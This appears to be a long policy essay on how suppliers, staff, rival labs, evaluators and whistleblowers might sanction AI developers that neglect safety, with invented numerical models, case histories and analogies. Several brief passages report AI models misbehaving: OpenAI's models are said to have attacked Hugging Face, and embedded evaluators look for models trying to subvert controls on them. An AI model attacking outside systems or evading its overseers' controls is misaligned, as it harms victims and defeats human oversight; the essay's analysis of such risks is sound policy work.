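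Staff can be more powerful than any of these if they act together. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. OpenAI could not have replaced them quickly. But they were defending an executive whom the board had dismissed for not being candid with it, and they were not demanding more precautions. Smaller departures affect a company less. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because of disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic. OpenAI still released ChatGPT two years later, and Anthropic became another competitor in the race.

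Parler's experience with distribution is more encouraging. Apple removed Parler's app from the iPhone store when Amazon dropped the company, and let it back in about four months later, after Parler agreed to filter hateful posts more strictly in the iPhone version. Parler could find another host for its website but had no other way to offer an iPhone app. It didn't apply the stricter filter on the web, where Apple had no control.

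### The cost of an input that can be replaced

An illustrative calculation, with invented values, shows how substitution weakens a refusal. Suppose a share *f* of a developer's work relies on some input. Replacing the input takes *T* months, and the substitute is *q* times as good as the original. Until the replacement is ready, that share of the work stops and the rest continues, so the developer loses *f·T* months of work. After that, its speed is lower by a fraction *f*·(1 − *q*).

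If 40% of the work relies on the input, replacement takes two months and the substitute is 90% as good, the delay is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 months and the lasting loss of speed is 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%. On its own, a 4% loss would reverse the race only if skipping precautions made the developer about 4% faster or less. The initial delay adds to this. A project that would have taken *N* months now takes

*T* + (*N* − (1 − *f*)·*T*)/(1 − *f*·(1 − *q*))

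For a 12-month project, this comes to 13.25 months. A careful rival needs 12*s* months for the same work, so it wins if *s* is below 1.10 and the refusal doesn't delay it. With *s* = 1.5, the rival needs 18 months, and the delay caused by the refusal is far too short for it to win.

| Invented example | Share of work | Months to replace | Quality of substitute | Lasting loss of speed | 12-month project takes | Largest speed advantage offset |
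|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several labelling firms | 10% | 1 | 95% | 0.5% | 12.2 months | 1% |
| The example above | 40% | 2 | 90% | 4% | 13.3 months | 10% |
| Main supplier of chips | 80% | 6 | 70% | 24% | 20.2 months | 68% |

In the middle example, the developer would have to spend nearly 15 months looking for a substitute, instead of two, for the refusal to offset a 50% speed advantage. A refusal also has less effect in a longer race, because the disruption takes up a smaller share of the time. If the project would have taken 24 months, the same refusal with a two-month search would offset an advantage of only 7%.

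Two simultaneous refusals can offset more than twice the speed advantage that one does. If two suppliers that each support a different 40% of the work refuse at the same time, the 12-month project takes 14.6 months, and the refusals offset a speed advantage of 22%, compared with 10% for one refusal. If all the work has to pass through the missing input, a single refusal offsets 28%. However, a developer that has spare stock, or learns of the refusal two months ahead, can have its substitute ready and avoid the initial delay.

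### What losing access to rivals' models can cost

AI companies use each other's models to write software, to compare with their own models, and sometimes to generate training data, a practice called distillation that usually breaches the terms of service. A developer that loses access to every closed model can still download an open-weight one, whose parameters its maker has published. The gap in capability between the best open and closed models therefore limits how much this kind of refusal can harm the developer.

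Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared models using an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day, its researchers found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. They counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. The gap was six months under a stricter test, which required the open model's estimated score to be higher.

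Four months may be an underestimate. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also notes that open models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their makers tune them harder for public ones, and that laboratories sometimes do not release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Later estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities and about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

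If all its rivals refused to supply it, a developer that had no good model of its own and relied on theirs for everything would have to use tools four to seven months out of date. At worst, all its work would be delayed by that long. A 24-month project would then take 28 to 31 months, which would offset a speed advantage of 17% to 29%. A real frontier developer would lose much less because it can use its own model, which may be as good as those it lost. The maximum delay could grow if closed developers also managed to stop distillation and open models fell further behind as a result.

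Many of the best open models in Epoch AI's data come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1. A refusal meant to make an American developer more careful could therefore increase the use of models from companies the refuser trusts even less.

### Refusals between AI companies

Frontier developers cut off access to their models, or announced that they would, four times in 2025 and 2026, but none of these refusals was simply a penalty for neglecting safety. Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies for national security reasons. OpenAI gave notice to the coding tool Cursor because it distrusted Cursor's new owner and had some concern about misuse. Anthropic's other two refusals were about competition and terms of service.

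The first target was Windsurf, a coding tool that sold access to several companies' models. In early June 2025, days after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of its supply of three Claude models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf protested that it had been willing to pay for the full capacity. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, mentioned a shortage of computing capacity but gave the main reason at a conference: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* reports that Windsurf stopped offering the models directly to free and trial users and temporarily cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Customers could still use Claude in Windsurf if they bought access from Anthropic.

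Windsurf soon found other companies that could supply the older Claude models, but it still lacked Anthropic's new Claude 4 models, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. Refusing to supply the newest model is harder to get round because fewer resellers have it. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Windsurf's leaders went to Google, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company and announced in July that Windsurf had full access to Claude again. Anthropic had objected to the expected owner, so the refusal ended when the ownership changed.

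News broke on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic had found that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude's coding tool in the run-up to the release of GPT-5, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that it had used the access for ordinary benchmarking and safety improvements (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). The tests included how Claude handled requests involving self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not clarify whether OpenAI would qualify.

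OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, six days after the cut-off became public. The refusal came too late to affect that model much, so it is weak evidence of how much a long refusal would hold a developer back. The dispute does show how a refusal can harm safety. Developers learn about weaknesses in their own models by comparing them with others, and this is harder when a refusal has no working exception for safety tests.

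Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but some Chinese companies reached Claude through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025 it barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries it did not serve, wherever the organisation operated. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use Claude for military purposes or to speed up the development of their own models through distillation. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

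Chinese developers soon offered replacements. Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, invited Claude's users to switch to its own model. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If that is right, the bar failed to prevent large-scale access. Chinese companies continued to release stronger models, and Epoch AI's estimate of the open models' lag rose only from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Too many other things changed in that time, including access to chips, for anyone to attribute the increase to Anthropic.

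The rule also has a weakness as a sanction. It restricts companies based on who owns them, so a Chinese-owned developer cannot regain access by adopting better precautions. A penalty of this kind might slow its target but gives it no reason to change its behavior.

The Cursor dispute lasted longest. SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed a cut-off date of 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It claimed that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk took over, and said that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. Engadget reports that Musk admitted to using OpenAI's output to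 train xAI's models.

OpenAI also cited its responsibility for how customers would use Astra, a forthcoming model with strong cyber capabilities, and said that it would not supply future models to Cursor in the meantime. That responsibility was the closest OpenAI came to giving a safety reason. It didn't accuse Cursor of anything, and its complaints about Musk's companies were about contracts rather than a lack of precautions.

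Substitutes were available from the start. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* notes that developers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts or go through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. An Anthropic co-founder promised more computing for Claude in Cursor, so OpenAI's main competitor stood to gain the lost business. Cursor also had 76 days' notice, which gave it ample time to prepare. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of user traffic. Using traffic as a rough stand-in for work, losing all of that without a replacement would offset a speed advantage of only about 5%.

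When the deadline came, OpenAI extended it. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement has stronger protections for how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Grok Build also gained the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

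The outcome could be a success for OpenAI, which wanted assurance about its terms and says it got better ones, or a retreat, since the target ended up with more of OpenAI's models than before. Outsiders can't tell how much SpaceX conceded without seeing the protections. OpenAI had reasons to settle, because developers used its models through the tool, among other places, and every customer that left would have strengthened a rival.

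Refusals can also make a supplier look unreliable. Truell complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", and Windsurf warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm others in the industry. A business that has watched this happen will want contracts with several model suppliers, so each refusal may make the next one less effective. A company can generally decide on its own to stop supplying another, though antitrust law limits what dominant firms may do. In 2026 the Pentagon put the same kind of pressure on Anthropic over its limits on military use, which shows that a developer can also lose business for keeping restrictions.

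### The boycott of KAIST

The clearest case of a refusal over the dangers of AI came from academics. In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading university, opened a research centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Its planned work included AI for command decisions, navigation for large unmanned submarines, aircraft training systems, and object recognition and tracking. A Korean newspaper described the project as part of a global competition to develop autonomous weapons.

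Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, asked KAIST for assurances about the centre and received none. On 4 April, he and more than 50 other researchers from about 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter announcing a boycott of the whole university. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its research projects until its president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

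The president, Shin Sung-chul, responded almost at once that KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. He promised that it would do no research that violated human dignity, including work on the kind of weapons described in the letter. Walsh and his colleagues called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after it began.

The signatories got the assurance they asked for, but it is uncertain whether KAIST changed any of its research. Shin maintained that the university had never planned to build such weapons, in which case the promise required it to give up very little. The centre stayed open, and the signatories had no means of inspecting its work. The boycott lasted five days, too short a time to be expected to slow a research programme.

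Several features of the boycott would be useful elsewhere. The demand was specific, the target could meet it with one public statement, and the researchers promised to resume work as soon as it did. KAIST could have found other collaborators, but a research university depends on its standing with the people who signed the letter, and it had no substitute for that. A frontier developer depends less on academics' goodwill because it can sell its models without publishing anything. It does need to recruit academics, so refusing to take jobs there is the closer equivalent.

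### Drug makers and executions

The campaign to stop drug companies from supplying US executions lasted much longer, with suppliers repeatedly refusing and states looking for new sources. Most US states that carried out executions by lethal injection in 2010 used an anaesthetic called sodium thiopental, and Hospira was its only American maker. Hospira planned to move production to Italy, where the authorities wanted a guarantee that none of the drug would reach executioners. Hospira couldn't give one, and in January 2011 it announced that it would stop making thiopental.

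The states had already begun to find replacements. Some imported thiopental from a small wholesaler in London until Britain restricted exports in late 2010. Oklahoma used another sedative, pentobarbital, that December, and other states soon did the same. In July 2011 the Danish company Lundbeck, which made pentobarbital, told its distributors to stop selling it to prisons. Texas then turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix small batches of a drug to order, while Florida and others tried the sedative midazolam. By the time Pfizer introduced its own controls in 2016, campaigners counted more than 20 companies that had tried to keep their drugs out of executions. States passed laws to hide the names of their remaining suppliers, and in 2024 Alabama carried out an execution with nitrogen gas.

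According to the Death Penalty Information Center, executions fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016 and 11 in 2021, before rising to more than 40 in 2025. The refusals can't account for all of the fall, because juries were also imposing far fewer death sentences, courts halted some executions, and the pandemic delayed others. Comparing states is more informative. Texas continued with few interruptions once it had a compounding pharmacy. South Carolina carried out no executions between 2011 and 2024, which it blamed on a lack of drugs, and resumed after a 2023 law let it keep its suppliers secret.

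The same refusals delayed one state by weeks and another by more than a decade. The delay depended on whether the state could find a small, hidden supplier, which no agreement among the large drug companies could prevent. AI developers can get around a refusal in similar ways, such as by using cloud resellers or accounts under false names. These methods work well for getting access to a model, but a developer could hardly obtain several hundred thousand chips in secret.

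The substitutes were sometimes worse for the people the refusals were meant to protect. Midazolam is a weaker anaesthetic than thiopental, and witnesses described prisoners gasping or struggling in several executions that used it. A developer that loses a careful supplier could likewise turn to one that has looser security or asks less about how customers use its products.

### The record of state sanctions

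Governments have imposed enough economic sanctions for researchers to calculate success rates, but researchers disagree widely about those rates. Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, in the second edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (1990), examined 115 cases since 1914 and counted 40 successes, or 35%. They scored each case on how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, both on a scale of 1 to 4. They counted a case as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more.

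Robert Pape reviewed the same 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted five, or 4% of the 115 cases. Of the other 35, he attributed 18 to the direct or indirect use of force, found that the target had not conceded in eight, classified six as trade disputes rather than economic sanctions, and judged three indeterminate. Elliott replied that his test was too strict because it gave sanctions no credit when they worked together with other pressure.

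Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to treat cases in which a government also used or threatened force. Pape's treatment of these cases is the better guide for private sanctions, because a supplier or a group of researchers cannot use military force. Taking away only those 18 successes reduces the success rate from 35% to 19%. Elliott's objection still matters in a different form, since a private refusal could work alongside a regulator's investigation or a lawsuit.

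The later edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), which covered more cases, again found that sanctions succeeded about a third of the time. Modest demands succeeded about half the time and the most ambitious ones less often. Running a particular test before release is a modest demand to make of an AI developer, unlike giving up its lead in a race it expects to be worth trillions of dollars. A government that can close its borders to a target's trade also has more power to enforce that larger demand than any supplier of AI companies does.

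These figures mostly describe sanctions that governments imposed, so they may understate the value of threats. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that a target willing to give way has good reason to do so before sanctions begin, so the recorded cases involve the most stubborn targets. KAIST gave its assurance before the boycott had done it much harm. SpaceX agreed to new terms while Cursor still had OpenAI's models, although OpenAI may have wanted the settlement more.

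## Exchanging information about safety and misconduct

Other parties will join a refusal to deal with an unsafe developer only if they learn what it did, so sharing news of misconduct can lead more of them to refuse. Developers also want safety information for their own use, so those who hold it could penalise a careless developer by withholding it. The exchanges that AI companies had set up by December 2026 do little to spread news of misconduct or to withhold safety information from careless developers.

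### How a bad reputation spreads

The economic historian Avner Greif described the best-known example in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989). The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean who sent goods to agents in distant ports and could rarely watch what the agents did. Greif argues from surviving letters that the merchants kept each other informed about their agents, and that none would hire an agent who had cheated another merchant in the group. Around 1055, word spread that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a trader's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he compensated the trader.

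News of cheating can deter it without reaching everyone. Suppose an agent gains 9 by cheating, and his future business with each of 20 merchants is worth 2 to him. If only the victim drops him, he loses 2 and is still 7 ahead, but if five merchants drop him, he loses 10, which is more than he gained.

Merchants who had lost nothing also had a reason to shun known cheats, as Greif argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993). An agent whom nobody else will hire has little future income to lose, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Avoiding cheats was therefore in each merchant's own interest, which removed the temptation to free ride. Edwards and Ogilvie dispute the evidence in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They find few clear cases of collective punishment in the merchants' letters and point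 out that the merchants also used courts. Greif rejects their reading.

Even if Greif is right, his mechanism is weaker for AI. An agent who cheats one merchant will probably cheat the next, but a developer that skips a test for dangerous biological knowledge may still pay its chip supplier on time. News of misconduct should matter most to those whom the same conduct could hurt, such as an insurer or a business whose systems a badly controlled AI agent might break into. A chip supplier that faces no such danger would need another reason to give up the sale.

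### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

Developers' main formal channel for exchanging information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. All its members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

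The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or defences. Information that a member skipped a promised test or ignored its own staff's warnings falls outside all three categories, unless the lapse also exposed a flaw or a threat. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety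 protocols, and announces a plan to try sharing with other frontier developers.

The Forum has a good reason to keep discipline out of the exchange. It warns that companies will share less if they fear it will lead to penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. Aviation handles the same problem by separating reporting from discipline. American pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for those who do. If AI developers used each other's reports of near misses as grounds for a boycott, the reports would probably stop.

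Excluding a careless developer from this exchange would also be a poor sanction. The developer would not hear about new jailbreaks, so its models would become easier to misuse, but its training runs would continue at the same speed. In the race model, exclusion raises the chance of disaster without reducing the speed advantage. A developer that neglects safety may also not value the information much. Exclusion would hurt more if customers insisted on secure models, or if the exchange included something that speeds up development, such as computing power.

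### Tests of rivals' models and warnings about copying

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and each published its findings. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they might have been wrong. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, supported comparing findings because designing such tests involves so many choices that "no single research team can explore the full space".

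Tests like these give a developer an informed critic with a motive to find faults. But the company being tested must consent, and a company with something to hide can refuse. Access is also easy to lose. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's use of Claude that August, soon after the tests, although OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated.

In 2026, frontier developers began to cooperate against distillation by Chinese competitors, according to The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*, a brief second-hand account that links the effort to the Forum. In June, the Forum's director warned a congressional subcommittee that copying a model through its outputs transfers its capabilities but not its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He also asked for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law.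 Asianet Newsable reports that Senators Banks and Schiff have proposed an exemption for some of this sharing.

This comes closest to what Greif described. If Anthropic bans a fraudulent account and tells OpenAI and Google how to recognise its owner, the owner can't simply move to the next supplier. Each company protects its own models by taking part, so free riding is less of a problem than with most sanctions. But the companies are protecting their revenue as well as the public, and they act against anyone who copies their models, even if the copier is otherwise careful.

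### Evaluators inside the companies

The Forum's exchange leaves out evidence about a developer's own conduct. Outside evaluators could supply it with the employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can examine the unpublished material and publish their conclusions.

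Anthropic's first arrangement of this kind is with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. METR had less freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which developers approved what non-public information it could disclose. Anthropic's other evaluators also have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish.

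OpenAI announced four assessors in November, with tighter limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI chooses which employees the team can interview and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a condition quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

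None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, as a safety researcher complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. OpenAI's staff may also be wary of talking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

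The right to describe missing evidence may be as useful as the findings to anyone deciding whether to refuse to work with a developer. A customer can't judge a redacted report, but can ask why the company withheld the material. Timing is a bigger weakness, because Apollo's four months end in March 2027, and in the race model a late sanction has to be much stronger.

### Can members exclude or penalise a developer?

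No existing exchange between AI developers has a published rule that lets members expel or penalise another member for neglecting safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires applicants to publish guidelines for assessing risks, support safety research, and have review processes that could delay or suspend a release, but it gives no procedure for removing a member that later falls short. A private rule may exist, since Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details of the sharing arrangement are public. But members fund the Forum and their representatives make up its board, so companies would have to vote against a rival that could later vote against them.

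Newer agreements are no stronger. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors in September 2026, and agreed in December to hire the auditors by the end of the year. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the accord sets no consequences for a company that fails to comply. Ten AI companies, not including Google or Meta, promised in Paris in November to give early warning of dangers, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce the promise.

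A planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might have more power. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly modelling it on FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA can fine and expel its members, and expulsion ruins a brokerage because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong. The AI companies want to launch their body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A developer it expelled could keep training and selling models unless customers or suppliers insisted on membership.

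A body with real power could also restrict competition. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when a competitor's model can reach the market. Independent evaluators could reduce this danger if they, rather than the member companies, decided who had failed to meet the threshold.

### Project Glasswing

Companies can also reserve a valuable model for chosen partners. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because attackers could use it to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic instead offered access to Project Glasswing, a consortium of more than 40 members including Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. Members may use the model only to find and fix vulnerabilities, and they share what they learn.

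Madhavi Singh argues on the competition policy site ProMarket that the consortium may break antitrust law, both by exchanging information among powerful companies and by jointly refusing to deal with everyone else. Google can secure its products before smaller competitors can, and CrowdStrike gets a tool that smaller security firms lack. Singh recommends that the companies ask the US Department of Justice to review the plan, as medical suppliers did with their joint projects during the Covid-19 pandemic.

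Although he was not answering Singh, Meserole, whose Forum includes Anthropic, defended Glasswing in his testimony as a way to get powerful tools to defenders before attackers have them. That is a good reason to restrict the model, but it doesn't explain why one security firm should have it and another should not. Anthropic could also argue that it alone decides who may use its model, and that its partners never agreed to exclude anyone.

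Glasswing is not a sanction on unsafe developers. OpenAI and Meta were absent from the consortium, but Singh does not attribute their absence to misconduct and finds the selection criteria unclear. Anthropic could use reserved access as a sanction by publishing safety conditions that an excluded company could meet to gain access. But the pressure might not last long. Anthropic published its technical report on Mythos Preview on 7 April, and by 30 April, according to Meserole's sources, the UK AI Security Institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete a complex simulated cyberattack.

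### False accusations

A mistaken accusation can do more damage when accusations spread easily. Suppose that 20% of developers are unsafe, and that an evaluator flags 80% of the unsafe ones but also 10% of the safe ones. Among 100 developers, it flags 16 of the 20 unsafe ones and 8 of the 80 safe ones, so one accusation in three is false.

A second opinion helps a great deal if the two evaluators' errors are independent. Both will flag an unsafe developer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a safe one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability that a developer with two flags is unsafe is then

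(0.2 × 0.64) / (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.94

Requiring two flags has a cost, because 36% of unsafe developers will now escape instead of 20%.

If the second evaluator merely repeats the first one's verdict half the time, perhaps because both relied on the same evidence, the probability falls from 0.94 to 0.77. The table also shows how much the probability depends on how common unsafe developers are.

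| Share of developers that are unsafe | One flag | Two independent flags | Two flags, with the second a repeat half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

A party can use these probabilities to decide whether to act. With one flag in the original example, a sanction is worthwhile if the harm of punishing a safe developer is less than twice the benefit of punishing an unsafe one. With two independent flags, the harm can be up to 16 times the benefit. If half the time the second flag only repeats the first, that limit falls to about three times. A customer might reasonably switch suppliers after one flag, but cutting off a developer's chips would require much better evidence.

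Warnings from different evaluators are seldom independent. Evaluators who visit the same company see documents the company selected and interview employees it approved. They also come from a small field and borrow each other's methods, and one evaluator, METR, works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Newspapers and customers may repeat one evaluator's finding until it looks like several separate findings.

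Evaluators may also share the mistakes of the AI models they use. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Two teams that gave the same records to the same model could easily make the same mistake. Clean reports from two evaluators are also weaker evidence if both saw the same selected material, because both can miss what the company left out.

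Accusations from rivals need even more caution because rivals have a conflict of interest. The accused developer should at least be able to see the evidence and reply before others act on it, even though that takes time.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows how accurate information can also increase danger. In its model, teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of precaution *σ* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *σ*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

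Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect *σ*·(1 − *e*), where *σ* is the leader's precaution. If it cuts its own precaution to just under *σ* − Δ, it wins and can expect almost *σ* − Δ. It will do this when

*σ* − Δ > *σ*·(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *σ* > Δ/*e*

To stay ahead, the leader must limit its precaution to Δ/*e*, which shrinks as the follower gets closer.

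If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose *σ* = *μ*/(2*e*). With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, *σ* is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. When the teams know both their own and each other's capabilities, the lead averages one third, and the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. Felstead cites the same paper in favour of collaboration because it also finds that enmity increases the danger. Collaboration that made rivals friendlier would reduce *e*, but if the rivals also learned how close the race was, some or all of the benefit could disappear.

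The result concerns information about capabilities and progress, so it gives no reason to hide a jailbreak, a stolen password or a method for making models safer. But some safety warnings also reveal capabilities. A developer that tells the Forum its unreleased model can carry out cyberattacks on its own also tells five competitors how much progress it has made. The effect may be small for released models, since anyone can test them, but it could be large for unreleased ones.

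News that a competitor has cut its testing carries a different risk, since it might lead other developers to cut their own. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players tended to copy a rival who had just been unsafe. Evaluators can avoid part of the problem if they confirm whether a company ran its promised tests but don't reveal how capable its model is. But those who impose a sanction need to know whether it is slowing the target, which requires information about the target's progress.

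## Reporting misconduct to authorities and the media

People can report a developer to a regulator or a newspaper without its permission, whereas developers choose what they share with each other, and evaluators inside a company work on terms it has accepted. Such reports have made AI companies change contracts and promises, sometimes within days, but the evidence that they slow a developer down is much weaker. The best-documented slowdown came after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI decided on those pauses itself.

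### From detection to a slower developer

Six things have to happen before a report slows a developer, and each can fail.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the misconduct | Nobody is monitoring, or the people who notice don't see why it matters |
| Evidence | The observer documents it | The developer owns the records, and copying them may break a contract |
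| Recipient | The report reaches someone with power or an audience | The incident is too small for the law to cover, or the observer tells the wrong person |
| Verification | The recipient confirms the report | The developer chooses what investigators see |
| Response | Officials, customers or the public act | No law applies, or the story fades |
| Slowing | The response delays development | The developer pays a fine and carries on |

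If each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, a report slows the developer in 0.8⁶ ≈ 26% of cases. If one step succeeds only 20% of the time, this falls to about 7%. These values are invented, but they show how one weak step can keep a good whistleblower law or a careful investigation from having much effect.

Delays in detecting, verifying and responding to misconduct also add up. In the earlier example of a race against a developer that was 50% faster, the sanction had to begin in roughly the first 27% of the race. If the unsafe developer needs 12 months to finish, that leaves a little over three months for all three steps.

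### Who can report

| Reporter | What they can see | Why they may stay silent or be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Internal tests, messages and decisions | They risk their jobs and may know only part of the story |
| Rivals | Released models, and attempts to copy their own | They gain if people believe the accusation |
| Victims | Damage to their own systems | They may not know who caused it, or may depend on the developer |
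| Outside monitors | Published documents, and whatever the developer shows them | They have to infer the rest |

Before anyone is hurt, only employees are likely to know that a developer skipped a safety test. Victims have better proof of harm but can report it only after it happens. Rival developers can go to the authorities together with less legal risk than in a boycott, since antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to government.

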